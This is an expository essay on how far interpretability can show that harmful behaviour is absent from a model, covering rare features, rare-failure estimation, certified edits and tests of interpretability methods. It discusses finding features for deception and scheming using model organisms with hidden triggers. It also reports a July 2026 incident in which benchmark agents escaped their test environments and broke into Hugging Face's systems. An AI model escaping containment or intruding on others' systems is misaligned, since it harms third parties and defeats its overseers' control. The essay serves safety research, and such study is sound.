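An explanation can be accurate on every prompt researchers have tried and wrong on the next one. Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, but most coverage scores come from samples of ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses a result from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which discarding the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The model evidently needs only its strongest activations for typical text. However, the people who first proposed mechanistic interpretability were worried about unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an average over typical text is a poor guide to that behaviour.

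Rare concepts are hard to cover because the autoencoder is trained to reduce reconstruction error averaged over the training text. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a perfect feature for it lowers that average by only a billionth of the error it removes on that token. The autoencoder can lower the average more by using the feature for a common concept.

Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept when the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so its threshold was around once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use, more than 80 times as many. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of occurrences, the autoencoder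 would also need proportionally more training text.

Even if a dictionary learned the feature, researchers might discard it. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65 per cent of the features in their largest dictionary were dead. Most of these were probably useless, but a feature that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of that size, and would then look the same as a useless one. It would be even harder to label, because people and automated labellers work out what a feature means from examples of text that activate it.

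A feature this rare in a sample may still fire often in a widely used model. If the model produced a trillion tokens a day, one active on a single token in a billion would fire about 1,000 times a day.

Chance seems to matter too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post, checked whether features from the smallest dictionary, including ones for terrorist attacks and plots to take over the world, had counterparts in the largest. Fewer than a third of the features checked did. The author inferred that whether a dictionary contains a particular important feature might depend on the random starting point of its training.

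A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary with no feature for New York City could still represent it by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. In the same way, a dictionary might represent a plan to deceive by combining features for secrecy, persuasion and the user's beliefs. Researchers would then have to recognise the combination, even though each feature also fires in harmless conversations.

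Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, raised a sharper version of this problem about a safety argument that Anthropic had sketched. Under that argument, developers would withdraw a model if features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan fired more than a handful of times. He asked how anyone would find those features, since dictionary learning generally finds only features that fire on its training inputs, and these should almost never fire in a safe model.

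He suggested that researchers could make the features fire by giving the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, prompting it to misbehave, or disturbing its activations until it did. They could also learn the features from an earlier version of the model, before safety training. For deception, they might use harmless examples, such as a model playing a dishonest car salesman, and hope that the same feature would fire when the model told a user that sabotaged code was safe.

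Each way has a weakness. Prompting may fail to elicit the behaviour that matters, because a good model shouldn't take a catastrophic action even when told to. A model reading someone else's harmful transcript may represent the idea of harm without having anything like an intention of its own. A model playing a salesman may activate features for fiction.

Goldowsky-Dill also proposed using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The flaw makes the relevant features fire, so a dictionary can learn them, and researchers can then look for the same features in the model they plan to release. The OpenAI team that found the toxic persona did something similar when it compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training. Goldowsky-Dill thought models with hidden triggers would be fairly easy to make, but a realistic model that secretly schemes against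 its developers would be much harder. Developers could instead wait for the first real schemer and study that, which he called a risky game.

All of these proposals assume that a feature that fires in the staged case would also fire in the real one. He thought researchers could gather enough evidence to find this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Anthropic's researchers agreed that finding such features was an open problem. They suggested that there might be no single feature specific enough, and that developers could instead watch for combinations, such as a feature for harmful intent that is active while features for fictional characters are not. They took no position on where the model organisms should come from.

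### Harms that nobody listed

Researchers would need a list of harms to decide what to ablate, even if they had a perfect dictionary and had checked it on every prompt anyone would ever send. If the list left out encouraging a user's eating disorder, their explanation would include the mechanism for it, but nobody would have marked it as a problem.

Other harms may have no mechanism of their own. For example, an office assistant might look up an employee's medical file, attach it to an email and send it to the employee's manager without the employee's consent. The same steps would be proper if the employee had agreed. If nothing in the model's input shows whether the employee agreed, the computation is identical in both cases, so no ablation could prevent the harmful email without also preventing the proper one. The developer would have to change something outside the model, such as requiring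 the employee's approval before the assistant can open the file.

In practice, a model usually has some information about its situation, but a useful skill can still do damage in the wrong place. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The benchmark was designed to measure hacking skill. A developer who ablated that skill would also lose the model's ability to find weaknesses in the developer's own software.

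A better target might have been the mechanism that led the agents to go beyond the test, if a separate one exists, but nobody seems to have looked for it. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own. He adds that the available tools may not have helped much, because the DeepMind team had written that most techniques work poorly on large models acting over long chains of reasoning.

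Investigations of this kind add a harm to the list after it has happened. Exploratory tools may sometimes find one beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues wanted attribution graphs to make few assumptions about what a model contains, so that researchers could find mechanisms they had not predicted, and many of their results surprised them. Researchers disagree about how much to expect from such discoveries. Marks guessed that finding problems nobody anticipated accounts for only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability, and thought that some of the DeepMind team would say it accounts for nearly all of it. Either way, no team can report what share of harms it has covered, because nobody knows how many there are.

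### What partial coverage is worth

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more useful than the vague and approximate kind, and thinks that if interpretability can help at all, rough versions should already help.

Finding nothing is much less informative than finding a harmful mechanism. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A simple calculation shows why. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their model contains a hidden harmful mechanism, and their search would detect it 30 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

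(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 per cent. With a search that detects 95 per cent of such mechanisms, it would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues judged that a failed search with their tools would justify only a very modest change of mind. Developers also rarely know the detection rate, and can't read it off a coverage score, because a tool that explains 90 per cent of the variance may detect none of the mechanisms that matter.

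Ablation can reduce harm as well as provide evidence. Suppose a model has ten separate mechanisms, each of which accidentally harms someone 100 times a month. If developers find and ablate seven of them, the total falls from 1,000 incidents a month to 300, even if the other three are never found. This requires that the seven stay ablated, that backup mechanisms don't take over, and that damage to other abilities doesn't cause new harms. If the tools find common, mild problems more easily than rare, severe ones, removing 70 per cent of the incidents may remove much less than 70 per cent of the harm.

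The benefit shrinks when someone is trying to cause the harm. An attacker who knows how to trigger all ten mechanisms, and tries them one after another, will succeed by the eighth attempt. The ablations would slow that attacker down, which could matter if the developers monitor for repeated attempts and block the account.

Partial coverage can also leave people worse off if developers rely on it too much. In the accidental case, they might offer the model to five times as many people because incidents fell to 300 a month. If the rate of harm per user stayed the same, there would then be 1,500 incidents a month, 50% more than before the ablations.

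## Can testing or proof show that a behaviour is gone?

After ablating five heads, the developers of the insulting model saw no insults in responses to 500 new test prompts. Suppose the model would still insult users at some small rate p. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

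For 500 prompts, the bound is 0.6 per cent. After 10,000 clean tests it is 0.03 per cent, or 30,000 insults in 100 million conversations, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one insult in 100 million conversations, the developers would need 300 million clean tests.

The bound holds only if the test prompts are drawn independently from the conversations people will have with the model. Suppose the model insults anyone who writes in a certain dialect, and 1 in 100,000 test prompts is in that dialect. A set of 10,000 test prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none in the dialect. If the developers then launch the model in a region where 1 per cent of users write that way, it will insult 1 per cent of users, more than 30 times the bound. Attackers cause the same shift deliberately by looking for prompts that trigger the behaviour and sending those.

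Asking each question only once can also mislead testers, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

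### Estimating rare failures

Some researchers try to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary tests to detect. Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) fed eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words, to transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that a model would produce for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They knew the true rates because they had run each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Their estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, so most of these tokens would probably not appear in an ordinary sample of that size.

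One of their approaches was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change:

rate ≈ average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if input x produces the output and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the real and altered distributions. Suppose 1 prompt in a million triggers a failure, and the altered distribution makes those prompts 10,000 times as common. About 100 of 10,000 samples will then fail. Each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x), which is 1/10,000, so the weighted failures add up to about 0.01. Dividing by the 10,000 samples gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in a million.

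The other approach extrapolates from activations. Suppose a failure needs two unusual internal signals at once, and each occurs independently on 1 prompt in 1,000. In 10,000 prompts, each signal will appear about ten times, but the two will probably never appear together. Multiplying their rates still gives the failure rate, 1 in a million. Wu and Hilton split each final activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned their 65,536 real activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

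Importance sampling was more accurate on average than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Unlike extrapolation, however, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate how often that code appears by treating the outputs as random. A secret trigger in a language model might be similarly hard to find.

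Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu retested the methods on the same models without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

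Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, it could estimate a chance of 1 in a million as six successive chances of 1 in 10. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token and varies them slightly. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised, and the one that overestimated did best when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. For a developer checking an ablation, a false estimate of zero is the most dangerous error because it makes a failed ablation look successful.

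Both studies concern a single next token after random text. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates from a network's weights how its activations would be distributed at each layer, without running any inputs. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs were random noise, so it isn't clear that the method would work on a trained language model.

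Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers. They steered each model away from refusing, drew answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method required access to each model's weights and relied on another AI model, which can make mistakes, to judge harm.

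Their estimates also showed that a result for one prompt is weak evidence about another. When they asked Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. When they asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the first figure by ordinary sampling, but even if it is far too low, the rewording made a large difference.

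*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. The method pauses partly written answers and groups them, at first by the model's activations. It then copies those in sparsely populated groups and divides each group's probability among the copies. For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates differed from the reference rates by 14 to 26 per cent, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for the method of Angell and colleagues. These harms were not very rare, with rates between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent. The lowest reference rate came from about 25 harmful answers in 10,000, so it was uncertain by about 20 per cent.

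A much rarer failure was a toxic story, which a small model wrote about once in 80,000 attempts. Averaged over 40 runs, estimates from the best versions of the method came within 5 per cent of the reference rate. But the estimates typically varied between runs by more than the rate itself, so a developer who ran the method once could get a badly wrong answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a general framework for such estimates and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

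A developer also needs to know how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the risk of the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by the same proportion. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have an exponent of about 2.7, which is a 0.2 per cent chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, which is a 1.7 per cent chance.

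When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. They assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts can therefore extend a test to more prompts of the same kind, but not to new kinds of attack.

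### A behaviour hidden between the tests

None of these methods can show that a failure rate is exactly zero. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that a large class of tests can't do so either, and then try to prove mathematically that a behaviour has been removed.

They begin with networks that have one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ρ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where every input is between 0 and 1, and ρ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output represents a skill, which is present for a given input if the output is above zero. An edit is a change to the weights or to the constants b₁ and b₂. It can ablate neurons, cut a neuron's connection to one output, or steer the network by adding constants to its neurons. If g is the edited network and R is a region of inputs, the removal claim for skill A is

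g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R.

Similar claims state that another skill, B, still works. A claim's certified radius is how far the input region R can grow in every direction, within the allowed inputs, before the claim fails. For example, skill B in one of their networks should be present when the second input is above 0.5. They first proved this for second inputs of 0.6 and above. The claim held down to about 0.504, so its certified radius was 0.096.

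Their theorem states that, for any region and any finite set of test inputs, some network can be ablated so that it passes every test even though the skill survives somewhere in the region. Skill B remains intact throughout its own regions, so checking it won't reveal the problem. The surviving part can be arbitrarily small.

To prove this, Uddin and colleagues place a narrow spike between the test points. Suppose a network has one input and a tester tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three extra neurons can produce

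spike(x) = 100 · [ρ(x − 0.51) − 2ρ(x − 0.55) + ρ(x − 0.59)].

This spike is zero up to 0.51, rises to 4 at 0.55, and is zero again from 0.59 onward. The person building the network also lowers the output for skill A by 2, and gives the main circuit a signal strong enough to overcome that. When the tester ablates the main circuit, only the spike and the lowered output remain. The output is −2 at all 11 test points, so the skill seems to be gone. But at 0.55 the output is 4 − 2 = 2, and it is positive everywhere between 0.53 and 0.57, so the skill survives there.

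More tests would not solve the problem, because a narrower spike would fit between them. Choosing each test based on the previous answers would not help either, if the tester follows fixed rules. A network with a suitable spike gives the same answers as one that has lost the skill, so the tester asks the same questions and reaches the same verdict.

Uddin and colleagues built an example model with two inputs. After the ablation, the model passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, and they proved that it preserved skill B. But skill A survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which lay between grid points 0.002 apart. A program that examined the weights found an input in that band.

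They then looked for the same problem in networks not designed to deceive a tester, training 80 networks for each number of inputs from two to five. They found no cases with two or three inputs, but three among the 160 networks with four or five. Each of the three had passed tests on a full grid of inputs and on 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B. Another 2 million random inputs missed the surviving regions, so by the 3/n rule each region probably covers less than 1.5 millionths of the possible inputs. The result shows that ordinary training can cause the problem, but these networks are far smaller than any language model, so it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

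The theorem does not apply to testers who choose inputs at random, because the builder can't place a spike between points that nobody has chosen yet. If the skill survives in a fraction δ of the region, m random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. The 3/n bound comes from this calculation. Random testing can therefore show that the surviving part is probably small, but not that there is none. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that inspect the weights, and these methods could find the three neurons that produce the spike.

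The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, whereas a language model that accepts prompts of limited length has only finitely many possible prompts. A tester could try them all in principle but not in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. The theorem shows only that some network would pass the tests when it should fail, so it is not by itself a reason to think that a particular ablation has failed.

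### Proving removal over a region

To prove a removal claim, Uddin and colleagues use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver searches the region for an input on which the skill survives. If it shows that no such input exists, the claim is true for the whole region. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample.

The solver can analyse the network exactly because each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs its input unchanged. Once the solver fixes which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations. But the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A network with 16 hidden neurons has up to 65,536, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations together, but as networks grow, this soon stops being enough.

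Standard transformers also contain exponentials and divisions, which this solver can't handle. For these, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits for the activations at each layer and carries them through to the output. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the score for a skill is

ρ(x) − ρ(x − 0.5) − 0.8.

The score never rises above −0.3, so the skill is absent. A crude version of the method would limit each term separately. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. This fails to prove removal because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Better versions track such connections, and they never prove a false claim if the program has no errors, but they can still fail to prove a true one.

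| Network | Method | Input dimensions varied | Certified radius for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden neurons | Exact solver | 2 | At least 0.6 |
| Simplified transformer, 8 wide, 2 heads | Exact solver | 48 | 0.016 |
| Standard transformer, 64 wide, 2 layers, 4 heads | Bound propagation | 448 | At least 0.009 |

The width is the number of entries in each token's vector. In the second row, the ablated circuit consisted of one attention head and three MLP neurons, and the proof covered every possible sequence of six tokens, allowing small changes to their vectors. When Uddin and colleagues allowed such changes in a version with a width of 12 and only one head, compared with 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, the solver ran out of time.

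The proof for the standard transformer covers only small changes to token vectors. Uddin and colleagues proved that the skill stays absent within a radius of 0.009, and an attack brought it back at 0.03, so the true limit is somewhere between the two. Replacing even one token with its nearest alternative moves the vector by 2.94, more than 300 times the proven radius, so the proof doesn't show that the skill stays absent when a user rewords a prompt. They also couldn't find a separate circuit of heads and neurons for the skill in this model, and instead removed the skill by blocking attention at certain positions.

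Part of a mechanism may remain even when the behaviour has been proved to be gone. In one small network, Uddin and colleagues proved that skill A was absent throughout the region, yet changing the input on which the skill depended could still move the output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit. That was never enough to cross the threshold. A stronger proof would show that the input has no effect on the output, and they achieved this for the simplified transformer.

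They also found that ablation was easier to certify than steering. Ablating neurons that have no connection to skill B can't affect that skill, but steering along the average difference between two sets of activations gradually weakened it in their toy networks. Stronger steering also doesn't always remove a skill more reliably. In one network they constructed, steering at strength 1 removed the skill, strength 2 brought it back, and strength 3 removed it again.

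### The harm needs an exact definition

A solver can prove that a behaviour is absent only if someone has defined the behaviour exactly. The skills that Uddin and colleagues removed have such definitions. One was detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and another was adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 5. There is no exact definition of an insulting sentence, so someone would have to settle every borderline case before a proof could begin.

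One way to define a behaviour exactly is to use another model as a judge. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it has bugs, ends its reply with "YES". Developers could define an insult in the same way. But a proof would then show only that the judge never flags an output, and it would have to cover the judge's computation as well as the edited model's. To show that the behaviour is gone, the judge would also have to classify every possible output correctly, including those written to fool it.

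Random testing is easier because people can judge each output as it appears, without a rule that covers every sentence in advance. They may disagree about some outputs. Researchers can therefore use the 3/n bound for insults today, although it is much weaker than a proof.

### Certificates for explanations

Researchers have more often tried to prove things about a model, or an explanation of it, than about an edit to it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

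They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without running the model on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs. Parts of the model the explanation didn't cover could still affect the answer, so the proof assumes that they lower accuracy as much as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, the opposite of the optimal ablation described earlier.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
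|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent |
| Analyse the model's separate pathways | About 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| Also use the explanation of each pathway | About 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower. In the third, the explanation leaves out details that slightly affect the model's answers, and the guaranteed accuracy falls sharply. One version that treated these details crudely guaranteed an accuracy of only about 3 in a million, although the models were almost always right.

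The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that the unexplained errors add up. Suppose ten parts of a model each have an unexplained error that could move the output up or down by as much as 0.3. In practice, many of the errors would cancel, and the total would usually be less than 1. But unless researchers understand how the errors combine, they have to assume in the proof that all ten point the same way and add up to 3. With more parts, the worst case soon becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful.

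*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more accurate explanation allows a tighter guarantee and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Compact proofs could also help with safety if someone replaced accuracy with an exact score for harm and applied the method to an edited model. The guarantee would still cover only average behaviour. If 95.3 per cent of answers are guaranteed to be correct, the other 4.7 per cent may be wrong, and these could include every answer that matters.

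Uddin and colleagues compare their work with several other certificates. Some show that a circuit behaves like the full model under certain replacements, or that a search finds a similar circuit when the data changes slightly. These support an explanation of a behaviour but don't establish what the model will do without the circuit. BlockCert does apply to edits, and gives an upper limit on how far an edit can move the model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. That limit doesn't show whether the behaviour is gone, because the outputs can change a lot and still contain an insult. It also doesn't rule out damage to other skills, which even a small change can cause.

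Certified unlearning shows that an edited model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without certain data, not that a behaviour is gone. If a developer removed a set of abusive messages in this way, the model might still insult people even though the certificate was valid, because a model trained without those messages might have learned to do so from other text.

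## How can the interpretability method itself be tested?

As an earlier calculation showed, finding no harmful circuit is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one if one existed. Ablation can't show whether it would have, because developers can ablate only what the method has already found. They need to know the method's detection rate and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports a harmful circuit that doesn't exist. The earlier calculation assumed a false-alarm rate of zero.

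Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model contains a harmful circuit, and the method's false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. If d is the detection rate, the chance that the model still contains such a circuit after an empty search is

0.2(1 − d) ÷ [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8 × 0.9].

| Detection rate (per cent) | Chance of a harmful circuit if the search finds nothing (per cent) | Chance if the search reports one (per cent) |
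|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.4 | 70 |
| 75 | 6.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 12 | 56 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the method raises the alarm equally often for harmful and harmless models, so its result can't help tell them apart. The false-alarm rate affects the chance that a model is harmful much less after an empty search than after an alarm. If the rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent in the first row, that chance would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent after an empty search and fall from 70 to 44 per cent after an alarm.

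To estimate a method's detection rate, researchers need to test it on models whose flaws they already know, and even then the estimate can be imprecise. If a method finds 19 of 20 planted circuits, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent rather than the observed 95. At the lower rate, a search that finds nothing would leave a risk of 6.5 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. The estimate also assumes that planted circuits are as hard to find as real ones.

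### Networks with known circuits

The simplest test uses a network whose mechanism is known because someone wrote it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then run a discovery method on the transformer and compare the result with the code. The tool can't compile anything close to a full language model.

Compiled transformers are also unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. A method that works on such tidy networks could fail on ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits:

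1. Assign each step of the known program to a component of the new transformer.
2. Run the program and the transformer on one input, replace the same step in both with its value from a second input, and penalise the transformer if the two outputs differ.
3. Replace the activation of a component that has no assigned step, and penalise the transformer if its output changes.

They added the third step to an earlier method. Without it, a network could give correct answers and pass the second step even if components outside the intended circuit contributed to those answers. The collection has 86 transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

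In tests on 16 networks trained to contain a known circuit, the ACDC algorithm did well, EAP-IG came close, and plain EAP did poorly. These networks are still easier to search than a language model. Each performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Training keeps the components outside the circuit inactive only on that task's inputs, so they may affect the output on other inputs.

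*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested discovery methods on a transformer with a known IOI circuit and on ordinary language models. The table compares some of the results. The first score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The second measures how much the behaviour of the method's circuits differs from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes.

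| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small on IOI (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, with gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, with gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching every connection separately gave the best score on GPT-2 Small but did worse than a random ranking on the only network in the comparison with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it judges each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when several are missing. With only one known circuit to test against, the exact ranking of methods may not mean much. But the result shows that a method can find circuits that reproduce a behaviour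 very well in one model and fail to find the true circuit in another.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular quantity. When a model computes 17 + 25, for example, it may represent the 1 that it carries to the tens column. Researchers replace that representation with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right place, the answer changes from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples, did best at this. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

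*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, methods that use non-linear functions to find such quantities substantially improved results. But more flexible methods can also find more false matches. Liu and Chen used planted pathways to show that distributed alignment search can succeed through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never use, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would count that as a success.

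All these tests specify which behaviour the method should look for. A good score is therefore evidence that the method can trace a known behaviour, but a developer looking for hidden flaws doesn't know which behaviour to specify.

### Does the method find things that aren't there?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, about 500 would appear to respond by chance.

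*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in research on neural networks. It demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model, using random weights. The network had learned nothing, yet some patterns in its activations on 300 film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier could also predict a review's sentiment from the activations with some success.

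Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations, but it doesn't fully explain the classifier's results. A random network still passes along information about the words it receives, so a classifier may learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible" even though the network doesn't use the difference. The paper cites similar false findings from sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods.

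One way to test an interpretability method is to repeat the whole analysis on the same network with random weights. Suppose a classifier detects deception with 85 per cent accuracy in a trained model and 78 per cent in random copies. Training then accounts for only 7 points, and most of the accuracy comes from information that was already in the text. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained version of the model, which helps show where and when the relevant structure appeared.

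The paper calls this test "a low bar". A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, and all 85 might pass a comparison with random weights. Considering only simpler explanations can leave fewer candidates, and more targeted interventions can help where the network has redundant mechanisms.

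Testing a method on random networks probably also underestimates how often it will raise false alarms in safety work. A commercial model has learned to write crime novels and explain fraud, so it has features for deception that may be harmless. A method could detect nothing in a random network and still misclassify these features as a plan to deceive the user.

Experiments that ablate or steer along a direction in the activations usually use a random direction as the control, as Nadaf's does. This control is easy to beat because removing a random direction does very little. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, such a direction holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Barez and colleagues recommend also comparing a method with stronger alternatives, such as individual neurons and the directions along which activations vary most.

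Statistical tests can also check whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied such tests to published circuits. In two of them, removing 20 per cent of the connections barely changed how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a claim about what information a component carries, whereas an ordinary ablation tests whether the component matters. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to measure how well an interpretation explains a behaviour.

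Take the sentence "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are". Suppose researchers think that one attention head detects whether the subject is plural, that the output depends on this head, and that nothing else in the model matters for the choice of verb. They could test the hypothesis as follows:

1. Replace the head's activation with its activation on another sentence with a plural subject, such as "The dogs near the house".
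2. Replace the activations of all the supposedly irrelevant components with those from sentences chosen at random, whether singular or plural.
3. Run the rest of the model and see how well it still predicts "are".
4. Repeat this for many sentences, with new replacements each time, and compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

If the circuit has several stages, the researchers work backwards from the output, choosing replacements for each component that match the original in the respects that matter under the hypothesis. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for the intact model, 0.7 for guessing, and 0.3 after the replacements. The hypothesis then accounts for 80 per cent of the performance above guessing.

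The sufficiency tests described earlier leave everything inside the circuit untouched. Causal scrubbing changes the inside too, so it can reveal when researchers have found the right components but misdescribed what they do. If the head also has to record which noun is the subject, replacing "keys" with "dogs" will disturb the prediction, showing that the researchers' description was incomplete. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes using the method to refine explanations of how one small model continues repeated sequences and how another checks whether brackets balance.

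A vague hypothesis can pass too easily. If researchers claim only that every component carries everything about the sentence, no other sentence can replace it under that hypothesis, so nothing changes and the score is perfect. Researchers therefore need to consider how specific a hypothesis is as well as its score.

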